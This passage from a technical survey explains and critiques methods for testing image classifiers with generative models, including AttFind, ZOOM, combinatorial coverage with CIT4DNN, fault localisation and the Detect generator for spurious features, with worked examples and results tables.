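A tester who copies this search should change two details. With ten classes, the search should continue until another class has the highest probability, rather than stop when the correct class falls to 0.50, because no other class can have a higher probability at that point. The tester should also divide each shift by the channel's standard deviation, since a shift of 5 may be very large for one channel and ordinary for another. Gradients should instead be multiplied by the standard deviation, to give the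 approximate effect of moving each channel by one standard deviation. An average digit is probably easier to recognise than most real ones, so the shift may overstate how much change the model tolerates.

The ranking can also help compare two classifiers. Le Coz and colleagues measured how far generated digits were from the centre of the correctly classified ones, and plotted accuracy against this distance. A classifier trained only on clean digits lost accuracy faster than one trained on the corrupted mixture. The distance worked best with about 100 influential channels. With most or all of the channels, accuracy no longer fell steadily as distance increased. The curves show which classifier is more robust overall, but not which feature accounts for the difference.

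### Changing every channel with AttFind

AttFind, the search method in *Explaining in Style*, measures the effect of an actual edit. It looks for channels that push images towards a chosen class *y*:

1. Collect images that the tested model assigns to some other class.
2. For each image, move every channel up and then down by a fixed amount, and record the change Δ in the model's logit for *y*.
3. Average Δ over the images for each channel and direction. Discard a channel if moving it either way raises the average.
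4. Select the channel and direction with the largest average.
5. Remove every image on which that edit raised the logit by more than a threshold *t*.
6. Repeat from step 3 with the remaining images until none are left or the list has *M* channels.

The published pseudocode would keep the loop running until both stopping conditions hold, but the accompanying text makes clear that either is enough to end it.

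Removing images keeps near-duplicates off the list. Suppose ten digits respond to three channels as follows, and *t* is 1.

| Channel | Δ for digits 1–6 | Δ for digits 7–10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 3.0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Height | 2.8 | 0 | 1.68 |
| Slant | 0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |

A plain ranking puts thickness first, height second and slant third. AttFind selects thickness, removes digits 1 to 6, and then selects slant, whose average over the remaining four digits is 2.0. No digits are left after that, so it never selects height.

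That gives a shorter and more varied list, but it can hide the real cause. If the thickness channel also makes digits taller, height may be responsible for both effects, but the tester would see only "thickness". Saving the whole table of Δ values lets the tester check which other channels affect the same images.

Step 3 also has a drawback, because it can discard a feature that causes errors. For example, a digit may become harder to read whether it leans far to the left or far to the right. If both edits push it towards the same wrong class, AttFind discards slant. Averaging gradients has a similar weakness, because positive and negative values cancel. A tester can avoid this by ranking the two directions separately.

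AttFind needs two generated images per channel for every starting image, or about 18 million images for 9,088 channels and 1,000 starting images. The Δ values stay the same from round to round, so the tester calculates them only once. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, a replication study, needed about a minute per image even at a resolution of 32 pixels.

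The results were far better than with Wu and colleagues' ranking, which is based on how channel values differ between classes. The table shows the share of 1,000 images whose classification changed after edits to up to ten channels. Both rankings were tested with an ordinary StyleGAN2.

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' ranking | AttFind |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% |
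| Sick or healthy leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 0% |

A channel can evidently differ between two classes without having much effect on the classifier. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that adjusting ten channels was rarely enough to change the classifier's answer. Even with a generator trained alongside the classifier, it took 40 channels to change the answer for 94% of the images.

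AttFind can also explain a single image. The simpler method, Independent selection, ranks the channels by their effect on that image. Subset selection adds one channel at a time, choosing each for its effect on top of the earlier edits, and stops when the classification changes. In one example, three small edits to a leaf together changed the classification, although none did so alone.

### Whether people recognise the ranked features

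The StylEx study used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to test whether people could tell the channels apart. Participants watched two animations of the same channel changing, then chose which of two other animations showed the same kind of change. The table shows the share of correct answers for the six highest-ranked channels, where guessing would give 50%.

| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' ranking | StylEx |
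|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| Cats or dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% |

Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the task with 30 people, who scored 94% for gender and 97.8% for age. They also rebuilt StylEx in different software and found the same four leading features for perceived age: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. However, they loaded the original trained weights, so the match does not show that a newly trained generator would produce the same features. When they trained their own small version on MNIST, some runs failed to converge. The successful run they show used a classifier that always predicted 8.

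People find it easier to match animations than to name a change. In the sample descriptions in the online supplement to *Explaining in Style*, participants sometimes agreed on the object but disagreed about what happened to it. For the glasses channel, one participant wrote "bigger glasses", another "glasses become smaller" and a third "eyeglasses become narrow". *Explaining in Style* labels the channel "Add/Remove Glasses". When van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the naming task, 90% of people used the word "glass" for one face channel and 90% used "eyebrow" for another. But the most common word for a channel affecting skin was "bright", at 37%, and for one affecting the teeth it was "tooth", at 30%.

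A failure report has to name the feature and state which of its values cause failures. People would give more useful answers if they were shown still images from before and after the edit, in a fixed order, rather than an animation that runs both ways.

### Testing named features with ZOOM

Luo and colleagues begin with a list of features in words. ZOOM gets a StyleSpace direction for each one from StyleCLIP and scales it to length 1, giving Δ*s*. It then looks for the edit strength *w* that most disturbs the tested model. To test one feature:

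1. Generate an image *x* = *G*(*s*) and record the model's output *f*(*x*).
2. Generate the edited image *x̂* = *G*(*s* + *w*Δ*s*) and calculate the loss below.
3. Adjust *w* by a small step that reduces the loss, keeping it between −ε and ε so that the image does not fall apart.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of iterations, then record |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̂*)|.
5. Average this difference over many images.

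The loss is

*L* = α*L*target + β*L*struct + γ*L*attr.

For a classifier with two classes, *L*target is the cross-entropy between the model's output for the edited image and the opposite of its original output, 1 − *f*(*x*). It falls as the prediction moves to the other class. *L*struct is based on structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of the original and edited images, and is meant to keep the overall image intact. *L*attr uses CLIP to compare the two images on the attribute the classifier is supposed to recognise. In a test of an eyeglasses classifier, for example, it discourages edits that add or remove glasses.

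The sensitivity score for feature *i* is

*h*ᵢ = E|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̂*)|,

the average change in the model's probability at the strongest edit the search found. ZOOM normalises the scores and plots them as a histogram. A tester should report the original scores as well. A model with scores of 0.30 and 0.10 has the same normalised histogram as one with scores of 0.03 and 0.01, though its output changes ten times as much.

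In Luo and colleagues' tests, a cat-or-dog classifier was especially sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils. An eyeglasses classifier responded strongly to bushy eyebrows, possibly because eyebrows and glasses occupy the same part of the face. Different prompt wordings, such as "a picture of a person with" and "a portrait of a person with" a feature, gave similar histograms for an age classifier. Luo and colleagues also tested ZOOM on classifiers with planted biases and extended it to several features at once.

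A low score may only mean that the search got stuck. Luo and colleagues compared ordinary gradient steps with steps that use only the gradient's sign. The ordinary steps changed 67% of an age classifier's predictions, and the sign-only steps changed 50%. The sign-only edits stayed closer to the original images, with an SSIM of 0.81 rather than 0.57, so the tester has to choose between a stronger search and cleaner images. For a single feature, the tester can check the search by trying a grid of edit strengths and seeing whether any of them affects the model more than the one ZOOM found.

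### Discovering features or starting from a list

The three procedures differ in what the tester must supply and how much computation they need. The computation figures below assume 1,000 starting images, 9,088 channels, and a ZOOM list of ten features with 100 iterations each.

| | Gradient ranking | AttFind | ZOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the tested model | Weights | Outputs | Weights |
| Features covered | Every channel | Every channel | Those on the list |
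| Approximate cost | 1,000 backward passes | 18 million generated images | 1 million optimisation steps |
| Output | Ranked channels without names | A short list of channels without names | A score for each named feature |

AttFind needs only outputs for the search itself, but training a StylEx generator also requires gradients from the tested model.

Searching every channel can reveal a cause that nobody suspected. It works less well for a feature spread over many channels, such as "young", because moving one channel at a time may give each part of the feature a low rank. A text direction can move all the parts together, but ZOOM can only report features on its list. For an unfamiliar model, it makes sense to search the channels first, then test the features this search suggests, along with any the engineer already worries about.

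Li and colleagues combine the two approaches by choosing which part of the image to edit in advance and using the classifier's gradient to determine the exact change. Let *g* be the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the latent code, and let the columns of *V* be perpendicular unit vectors that span the allowed changes, such as those affecting only the mouth. The projection *VV*ᵀ*g* is the allowed direction that raises the score fastest. In the mouth example, the resulting edit shows the tester what kind of mouth raises the score. The calculation assumes small steps, so larger edits may also change other parts of the face.

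A vision-language model can also write the list of features to test. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) gives one a few sample images and asks for a hierarchy of features, such as facial hair, then beards, then particular styles of beard. A diffusion model makes the image edits. The search scores the broad groups, keeps the best few, and tests more specific features only within those groups. It keeps a specific feature if that feature scores higher than its parent.

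In tests by Kazimi and colleagues, adding a collar, which a tester might not think to list, made a classifier much more likely to label an animal as a dog. But if beards in general have little effect, the search never reaches the one beard style that does affect the model. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that the list may omit features in specialised fields and that the edits may have side effects. Fifty people gave the edits about 3.2 out of 5 for how well they isolated one feature, for both birds and faces.

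In a second study, 35 people chose the correct feature 88% of the time with Kazimi and colleagues' method and 77% of the time with StylEx. However, they saw the feature's name next to the image only with the first method, so its higher score is weak evidence that its edits are clearer.

*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025), which shares its name with Kazimi and colleagues' method, keeps the search open-ended. It trains a diffusion autoencoder with the classifier's output as part of its code, much as StylEx does with a GAN. It then learns a set of directions, training each one to change different images in similar ways and to make changes unlike those of the other directions. The ranking follows AttFind but tests only the learned directions instead of thousands of channels.

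For a classifier of drug-treated breast cancer cells, this produced three directions. One removed the cytoplasm and most of the cells, another removed the cytoplasm but kept some of the nuclei, and the third drew the nuclei together and dimmed the red colour. Two of the three removed cytoplasm, so training the directions to differ does not guarantee that each changes a separate feature.

*Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024) gives the generator the classifier's confidence as an extra input instead of ranking features. The tester can keep the random code fixed, request a confidence of 0.7 instead of 1, and see how the digit changes. On corrupted MNIST, the less certain versions had odd shapes, noise and blur. The classifier's actual confidence often differed considerably from the requested value, and several features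 could change at once, so the method is better suited to suggesting features than to measuring their effects.

### What the rankings leave out

A gradient describes an infinitesimal change, and a larger edit can have a different effect. Suppose an image's margin (the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit) is 4. Changing one channel lowers the margin by 0.5 per standard deviation. Changing another has no effect until two standard deviations, when a line appears across the digit and the margin drops by 5. Ranking by gradient puts the first channel higher, but changing it by three standard deviations leaves a margin of 2.5, while the same change to the second causes a failure.

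When Le Coz and colleagues looked for failing edits, they had to skip some highly ranked channels that had no effect on the classification.

Averaging gradients of probabilities also gives too much weight to images the model is unsure about. The slope of a probability *p* with respect to its logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 at *p* = 0.6 but only about 0.001 at *p* = 0.999. For the same effect on the logit, an image at *p* = 0.6 therefore counts about 240 times as much in the average as one at *p* = 0.999. StylEx avoids this by using logits.

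A practical compromise is to use gradients of the margin to shortlist perhaps 200 channels, then measure the effect of actually editing each one. With 1,000 images and two edit directions, this takes 400,000 generated images, instead of 18 million for all channels. The tester should also edit a random sample of the remaining channels to see how often the shortlist omits one that matters.

Averages can also hide failures. Suppose 1,000 faces all have a margin of 2. One edit lowers the margin by 4 on 50 faces and has no effect on the rest, for an average of 0.2. Another lowers it by 0.3 on every face. The second edit has the larger average effect but causes no failures, while the first causes 50. Looking at the largest effects, and at which images they occur on, can reveal such failures. For one face, van de Geijn and colleagues found that a receding hairline and a covered neck were among the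 five most influential changes, though neither was among the leading features overall.

Even a large effect on one image may not cause a failure. If a two-class model's probability for the correct answer falls from 0.99 to 0.60, that adds 0.39 to ZOOM's score, but the answer is still correct. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 adds only 0.04 but makes the answer wrong. ZOOM also pushes every prediction towards the opposite class without using the true label, so an edit that corrects a wrong prediction raises the score too.

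The StylEx paper notes that when an edit changes the classifier's output, the correct label may or may not have changed. The paper aims to explain what a classifier has learned, and van de Geijn and colleagues noted that it shows no examples of misclassified images.

To rank features by failures, the tester should start with labeled images and count, at each edit strength, how many correct answers become wrong and how many wrong answers become correct. The difference between the two counts gives the effect on the failure rate, but an edit that causes 50 failures and fixes 50 others would then appear harmless. The tester also has to exclude edits that change an image's true label. Chen and colleagues' test generator distinguishes these edits from those that preserve the label by treating relevant and spurious features separately.

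## Finding failures caused by combinations of features

Ranking features one at a time misses failures that occur only when two features change together. Suppose a model classifies a digit correctly with a margin of 4. Thinning the strokes lowers the margin by 2.5, and so does slanting the digit. Either edit alone leaves a margin of 1.5, so the answer stays correct, but making both edits lowers the margin to −1 and the model misclassifies the digit.

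In this example the effects add up, so a tester who recorded the margins could have predicted the failure. Features can also interact. For example, slanting might do no harm until the strokes are so thin that they start to break up, so only a test with both changes would reveal the problem.

The same difficulty arises with settings in conventional software. Engineers use combinatorial testing to choose a manageable set of tests that includes every combination of a few settings at least once.

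### Covering every pair of intervals

To apply this to a VAE, the tester divides each latent dimension into intervals of equal probability. VAE training pushes each dimension towards a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the boundaries of ten such intervals are −1.28, −0.84, −0.52, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.52, 0.84 and 1.28. For each test, the tester chooses one interval per dimension, draws a value from each chosen interval and decodes these values into an image.

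A set of tests has full *t*-way coverage if, for every choice of *t* dimensions, every combination of their intervals occurs in at least one test. Such a set is called a covering array. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect of *t* with handwritten zeros that vary in thickness and slant, each divided into ten intervals. Ten zeros are enough for 1-way coverage if they pair the first interval of thickness with the first of slant, the second with the second, and so on. If the thinnest strokes are in the first interval and the strongest slant is in the tenth, none of these zeros has both. Full 2-way coverage takes 100 zeros, one for each pair of intervals.

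With *k* dimensions and *p* intervals in each, the number of combinations is C(*k*, *t*) × *pᵗ*, where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* dimensions. Six dimensions with ten intervals each give these figures:

| Coverage | Combinations | Minimum number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single intervals | 6 × 10 = 60 | 10 |
| Pairs | 15 × 10² = 1,500 | 100 |
| Triples | 20 × 10³ = 20,000 | 1,000 |
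| All six dimensions | 10⁶ = 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The minimum follows from a count in *Disjoint spread systems and fault location* (2021), where one test on *k* factors covers C(*k*, *t*) combinations. Here each test covers 15 pairs, so covering 1,500 pairs takes at least 100 tests. Actual arrays are usually larger because some combinations occur more than once.

NIST, the US standards agency, reports that in several studies of conventional software, tests covering combinations of four to six settings found every fault that exhaustive testing found. A neural network responds to all its inputs at once, so its failures may depend on larger combinations.

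Equal-probability intervals also make extreme values rare. The outermost interval contains every value above 1.28, but only about 6% of random draws from it exceed 2.5, so a test labelled "strong slant" will usually have a moderate slant.

### From measuring coverage to generating tests

The idea began as a way to judge existing test sets. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, proposed manifold combination coverage, the share of latent-space combinations that a set of images covers. They trained a VAE with eight latent dimensions on MNIST and divided each dimension into three intervals, giving 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Test images of a single digit covered between 14% and 30% of these, and images of all ten digits covered 83.6%. Neuron coverage, the share of the tested model's neurons that the tests activate, was about 73% in every case, so it hardly differed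 between a test set containing only 1s and one containing every digit. The class label was the only feature compared, so the results do not show whether manifold combination coverage responds to thickness or slant.

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a tester can decode an uncovered combination to see what kind of image is missing. When they left out the digits 2 and 6, some of the uncovered combinations decoded to 2s and 6s. Images chosen for coverage caused failures less often than randomly chosen ones on MNIST (7% to 8%, compared with about 11%), but more often on images for predicting steering angles (31% to 65%, compared with 16% to 17%). The driving test images came from different conditions than the training images, which probably favoured choosing varied tests.

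Covering every combination across all dimensions soon becomes impossible. Dola and colleagues calculate that some of their VAEs would have around 10⁸¹ combinations. Their Input Distribution Coverage counts only *t*-way combinations, usually triples, and ignores dimensions the VAE does not use. It also excludes combinations whose codes would all be at very unusual distances from the origin. With five dimensions, for example, 99.99% of random codes are between 0.25 and 5.22 from the origin, so it excludes any combination with no point in that range.

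They checked the measure on dSprites, whose five factors are known. They started with images that had only some values of one factor, such as the two smallest sizes, then added either images with a new value or at least nine times as many images with the existing values. Before coverage levelled off, adding the new value raised it more in 585 of 750 comparisons. In one example, about 12,000 images of a third size raised median coverage from 60.6% to 70.9%, while about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%.

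The result was statistically significant for shape, size and both position factors, but not for orientation (*p* = 0.99). Dola and colleagues suspect that symmetry is the reason, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn. The experiment added values of one factor at a time, so it tested sensitivity to new feature values more directly than sensitivity to new combinations.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of failures found. This is weak evidence, because each test set in the sequence contained all the previous ones, so neither number could fall.

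### Generating the missing combinations with CIT4DNN

CIT4DNN, the tool in the 2024 study, builds a covering array first and then decodes it into images, which guarantees full coverage. The array depends on the number of dimensions and intervals but not on the dataset, so a tester can reuse it with another VAE that has the same number of dimensions. Rearranging the array's columns gives a new set of tests with almost no extra work.

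Extra dimensions add relatively few tests. With 20 intervals per dimension, covering all triples took 14,658 tests for a nine-dimensional VAE trained on MNIST and 29,702 for a 30-dimensional one trained on photographs of house numbers. The number of triples rises from 672,000 to about 32 million, but each test in the larger space also covers many more of them.

CIT4DNN counts a fault when two models trained on the same data disagree about an image. Dola and colleagues compared it with SINVAD, an earlier tool that searches a VAE's latent space for images near a model's decision boundary. In their introduction, they report that CIT4DNN achieved 9 times the coverage and found 6.5 times as many faults. In their results section, the advantage is smaller for ordinary inputs. CIT4DNN's coverage was five times SINVAD's, but SINVAD found more faults on MNIST (842 against 671). Rearranging the array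 once to get a second set of tests raised CIT4DNN's total to 1,339. Generating both sets took 50 seconds, while SINVAD ran for five hours.

CIT4DNN unsurprisingly leads on coverage, since it guarantees full coverage. Random sampling is a more informative baseline. It also covered every triple for ordinary MNIST inputs, but it needed about 100,000 images, compared with 14,600 for CIT4DNN. The smaller test set matters most if people have to label the images.

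Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, a later version of DeepHyperion, by placing the generated digits on DeepHyperion-CS's maps of three features chosen by people: brightness, orientation and pen movement. A mixture of ordinary and rare digits from CIT4DNN filled more map cells than DeepHyperion-CS did, in under two minutes instead of an hour. Covering triples also filled more cells than covering pairs. At least on MNIST, variety in the latent space produced variety in named features.

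The rare inputs come from codes at a distance from the origin that only about one random code in 10,000 has. The table shows how often the two models disagreed.

| Dataset | Ordinary inputs | Rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Simulated driving | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Some of the increase on MNIST may come from unreadable digits, which have no correct label. Dola and colleagues measured image realism only for ordinary inputs. Counting disagreements between the two models also misses cases where both make the same error.

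*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents Latte, which found 2,756 disagreements in 10,000 MNIST tests, compared with 718 for CIT4DNN. Latte uses a VQ-VAE, whose codes come from a fixed list of vectors, and moves an image's code part of the way towards an example of another class. The directions it moves in therefore do not correspond to named features, and the correct label may change.

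### Narrowing failing tests to one combination

A covering array shows that some combination causes failures without showing which one. In the six-dimensional example, a failing test contains 15 pairs of intervals, and any of them could be the cause. If the array had only 100 tests, each pair would occur exactly once, so no other test could rule out any of the 15.

An array that covers triples can identify which pair of features causes a failure. Suppose digits fail only when they have thin strokes and a strong slant, and always fail then. A failing digit might also have medium height and a wide loop. The array must combine that height and loop width with every interval of thickness, so it includes digits of medium height with wide loops and thicker strokes. Those digits pass, which rules out medium height with a wide loop as the cause. The same argument rules out every other pair except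 thin strokes with a strong slant, because each leaves out either thickness or slant.

*Disjoint spread systems and fault location* studies test sets designed to identify faulty settings from the pattern of passes and failures alone. Other methods add tests after a failure. Ghandehari, Lei and colleagues developed BEN, a tool that starts from a *t*-way test set and searches iteratively for a combination of *t* or more settings that causes failures. *Locating Minimal Fault Interaction in Combinatorial Testing* describes a simpler method, which changes one setting of a failing test at a time and treats the setting as part of the cause if the test then passes, or as irrelevant if it still fails.

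In a six-dimensional latent space, the simpler method needs six extra images, each with one dimension moved to an ordinary value. It works only if the test contains a single harmful combination. Suppose a digit is thin, slanted, tall and wide, and that thin with slanted and tall with wide are each enough to cause a failure. Undoing any one change leaves the other combination in place, so the digit still fails and every dimension appears irrelevant.

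*Fault Localization Based on Failure-Inducing Combinations* defines a failure-inducing combination as one that makes every test containing it fail. Combinations of latent intervals will rarely meet this definition, because slants of 1.3 and 3 fall in the same interval and the digit's other features also affect the result. If thin, slanted digits fail 30% of the time, a single passing test would wrongly rule out this combination as the cause. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes a similar problem with follow-up tests on nondeterministic systems.

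A tester can compare failure rates instead. In CIT4DNN's MNIST array, each pair of intervals occurs in about 37 tests on average. At the overall failure rate of 5.2%, a pair would have about two failures, while a pair with a 30% failure rate would have about 11. But there are 14,400 pairs, so even if failures occurred at random, about eight pairs would have at least eight failures. The tester should therefore treat the pairs with the highest failure rates as candidates and test each on perhaps 100 newly generated images. Checking each interval separately also helps, since a pair may have a high failure rate because one feature, such as thin strokes, causes failures by itself.

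### What entangled dimensions do to the result

Even a correct localisation identifies only intervals of latent dimensions, such as the lowest interval of dimension 3 combined with the highest of dimension 5. Byun and Rayadurgam warn that a tester cannot control which human-understandable feature each dimension learns. Dola and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no available method could accurately identify the features in a latent space, and that their coverage measure did not need such a method. For CIT4DNN, they chose VAEs for their image quality, not for how well the dimensions separated features.

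If dimension 3 mixes thickness with height, the reported combination is as ambiguous as a failure found along that dimension alone. More tests of the same kind will not resolve the ambiguity.

A feature spread over two dimensions causes a different error. Suppose thickness is (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and the tested model fails whenever thickness falls below −2.5. Setting *z*₁ to −2 and leaving *z*₂ at 0 gives a thickness of −1.41, and the model passes. Setting both to −2 gives −2.83, and the model fails. Fault localisation would report a combination of two dimensions, although thin strokes alone are responsible.

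Spreading a feature across several dimensions can also undermine coverage. If slant is likewise a mixture of *z*₃ and *z*₄, a thin digit with a strong slant needs suitable values in all four dimensions. An array that covers every pair of values, or even every triple, may not include a suitable combination of four. Covering unnamed dimensions can still encourage variety, but it does not guarantee that every pair of nameable features occurs.

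When features can be measured directly, the tester can avoid much of this by measuring the generated images. For digits, the Morpho-MNIST program can measure the thickness, height and slant of the digit in each image, and the tester can look for combinations of those values on which the network fails unusually often. Full coverage is no longer guaranteed, but the tester can see which combinations are missing and generate more images to fill the gaps.

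### Searching several named features at once

ZOOM begins with named features, so any combination it finds already has a description. For several features, it adds their StyleSpace directions together and adjusts all the edit strengths at the same time:

*x̂* = *G*(*s* + Σ *w*ᵢΔ*s*ᵢ).

Luo and colleagues started with bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin and a pointy nose, then added three more features one by one. The table shows the flip rate, the percentage of edited images for which the classifier's prediction changed.

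| Features in the search | Perceived age | Big lips |
|---|---|---|
| Original five | 61.95% | 83.47% |
| Beard added | 72.08% | 90.07% |
| Smiling added | 87.47% | 96.27% |
| Lipstick added | 90.96% | 94.07% |

Running the search for 200 iterations raised the final flip rate for age to 92.91%. The big-lips classifier's flip rate fell when Luo and colleagues added lipstick as a feature, even though the search could have left lipstick at zero and used only the earlier edits. The fall therefore comes from the search itself or from the loss terms that keep the image similar to the original.

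The higher flip rates do not show that the failures required a combination of features. Smiling raised the age classifier's flip rate by about 15 percentage points, but smiling alone might have changed many of those answers. Some flips may also be correct, because an edit can change the true label.

The search can leave all eight features with nonzero edit strengths, which explains the failure poorly. A tester can shorten the list by setting one strength to zero at a time and keeping it there if the classifier still gives the wrong answer. When no more features can be removed, each remaining one is necessary for that particular edit to cause the failure. If only one remains, the failure did not require a combination of features. The result can depend on the order of removal, so the process is worth repeating in several orders.

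## Separating spurious features from features that change the correct answer

A glasses detector should change its answer when an edit removes a person's glasses, but not when it only raises the eyebrows. Chen and colleagues' test generator, Detect, is designed to determine automatically whether each StyleGAN2 style channel that influences the tested model can also change the correct answer.

### Definitions and pass/fail rules

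Detect's definitions concern pairs of images, *x* and *x*′, that differ in only one feature. The feature is relevant if the correct label differs in at least one such pair, and irrelevant if the correct label is the same in every pair. An irrelevant feature is spurious if, for at least one pair,

|*F*ₜ(*x*′) − *F*ₜ(*x*)| > τ,

where *F*ₜ is the tested model's logit for the target class and τ is a threshold that the tester chooses.

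An oracle is the rule that decides whether a test passes, and Detect has one for each kind of feature. For an irrelevant feature, the test fails if the logit changes by more than τ, even if the answer is still correct. For a relevant feature, the answer should change at some point, so Detect finds the smallest edit that changes it and checks whether the new answer is right for the edited image. For example, a glasses detector fails if it stops detecting glasses while the frames are still plainly visible.

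A feature is relevant if changing it changes the correct answer for even one image, so no number of image pairs can prove that it is irrelevant. Suppose the task is to detect glasses, and a channel makes their frames thinner. Heavy frames stay visible, but thin wire frames disappear, which changes the correct answer. The channel is therefore relevant, but a tester who tried it only on heavy frames would conclude that it was irrelevant.

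### How Detect finds and labels channels

Detect edits the S space because of the disentanglement score of 0.75 reported for it earlier. For a glasses detector, it works as follows:

1. Generate a face from a random code and record the tested model's logit.
2. Add random noise to the style code ten times, calculate the gradient of the logit with respect to every channel each time, and average the results. This method, SmoothGrad, is less erratic than a single gradient. Keep the 15 channels with the largest averages in each coarse or middle layer and the top five in each of the finest layers.
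3. Move each of these channels by a fixed distance of 10, in the direction that should weaken the model's current answer. Call the channel influential if the logit falls by more than 40% of its original size.
4. Show a vision-language model the original face, the edited face and a mask of the changed pixels, and ask whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. Repeat this for other faces that the channel influenced, and label the channel relevant or spurious by majority vote.
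5. For each relevant channel, search for the smallest edit that changes the tested model's answer, and ask the vision-language model whether the person in that image is wearing glasses. For each spurious channel, keep the original label.

The labelled images can then serve as extra training data for the tested model.

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of screening channels on 50 random faces. Editing the channels that SmoothGrad selected lowered the logit by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.51 for a single gradient. This difference is small relative to the standard deviations, which were both above 1.2. Both methods took about six seconds. The third method, changing each of the 9,088 channels slightly and rerunning the model, took 140 seconds, and editing the channels it selected lowered the logit by only 0.06. That is surprising, because small changes should approximate the same gradient.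 The weak result matters in practice because only this method works without access to the model's weights.

The fixed distance of 10 is another weak point. Scaling the distance by each channel's standard deviation would be safer, although Chen and colleagues argue that style values stay within a stable range.

### Whether people agree with the labels

To choose a vision-language model, Chen and colleagues recruited 69 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who answered 1,069 questions. Some questions asked about the effect of an edit, as in step 4, and others asked for the correct label of an image near the decision boundary, as in step 5. They discarded 22 submissions that failed attention checks, then measured how often each model's answers matched those of individual participants and of the majority.

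The models did worse at judging edits than at labeling single images. On single images, all but one of the models agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another. On edits, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a fairly small model, and OpenAI's o4-mini agreed best with people. Chen and colleagues used the Qwen model in their other experiments because it was also cheap and fast.

This is decent evidence that the model can tell whether someone is wearing glasses, a task that takes no special knowledge. It is weaker evidence about the channel labels, because participants judged individual edits and a channel may affect different faces differently. The question about edits also allows only two answers, "changed" (glasses were added or removed) and "stayed the same". A half-erased frame must be given one of these answers, whereas the question about single images allows "ambiguous".

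### Two accurate glasses detectors

Chen and colleagues applied Detect to two glasses detectors, starting from 88 random codes. The first was ResNet50, a convolutional network whose layers they had all trained on CelebA. The second was SWAG ViT, a vision transformer they chose because it is reputed to resist spurious features. They left its pretrained layers unchanged and trained only two new layers on top.

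The table shows the results. Recurring channels are those that influenced the model on more than one image, and the labels cover only these.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy on glasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential edits | 548 | 524 |
| Influential edits to recurring channels | 415 | 168 |
| Influential channels | 236 | 450 |
| Recurring channels | 94 | 60 |
| Edits labelled relevant / spurious | 329 / 86 | 55 / 113 |
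| Channels labelled relevant / spurious | 68 / 36 | 39 / 56 |
| Relevance ratio | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The relevance ratio is meant to be the share of a model's influential channels that are relevant, meaning that they can change the correct answer. It is 65% for ResNet50 and 41% for SWAG, although their accuracies differ by only half a percentage point.

ResNet50's leading spurious features included frame style, eyebrow height and clothing. SWAG's were broader image properties, such as face width and contour, lighting intensity, and exposure. Chen and colleagues suspect that SWAG's frozen layers kept it from adapting to the task. That may be right, but the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference is responsible.

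They also tested YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 50 generated cars. Its leading spurious features included colour saturation, a bronze tint and contrast.

### Channels that seem to have both labels

The relevant and spurious channels add up to more than the number of recurring channels. ResNet50 has 68 relevant and 36 spurious channels, which makes 104, but only 94 recurring channels. SWAG has 39 and 56, which makes 95, but only 60 recurring channels. The published ratios of 0.65 for ResNet50 and 0.41 for SWAG match 68/104 and 39/95, so they divide by the larger totals.

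The most likely explanation is that some channels received both labels, at least 10 for ResNet50 and at least 35 for SWAG. This inference conflicts with the majority vote that Chen and colleagues describe, which should give each channel a single label, but SWAG's edit counts support it. Every recurring channel influenced at least two images, so a relevant majority would require at least two relevant edits per channel. The 39 relevant channels would then need at least 78 relevant edits, and SWAG has only 55.

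A reporting error could also be involved, because the counts disagree elsewhere. If each edit changes one channel, each channel that influenced only one image should account for one edit. Leaving out 142 such channels for ResNet50 should remove 142 edits, but it removes only 133. For SWAG, leaving out 390 channels removes only 356 edits.

If some channels do have both labels, and every recurring channel has at least one, the breakdown is as follows.

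| | ResNet50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 58 | 4 |
| Spurious only | 26 | 21 |
| Both | 10 | 35 |

Between 62% and 72% of ResNet50's channels are then relevant, depending on whether channels with both labels count. For SWAG, the range is 7% to 65%. At the top of that range, SWAG would be nearly as good as ResNet50.

Counting edits instead of channels avoids the problem. By that count, 79% of ResNet50's influential edits were relevant (329/415), compared with 33% of SWAG's (55/168). This supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that ResNet50 relies more on relevant features, at least for the recurring channels. But recurring channels make up only 13% of the channels that influenced SWAG, compared with 40% for ResNet50.

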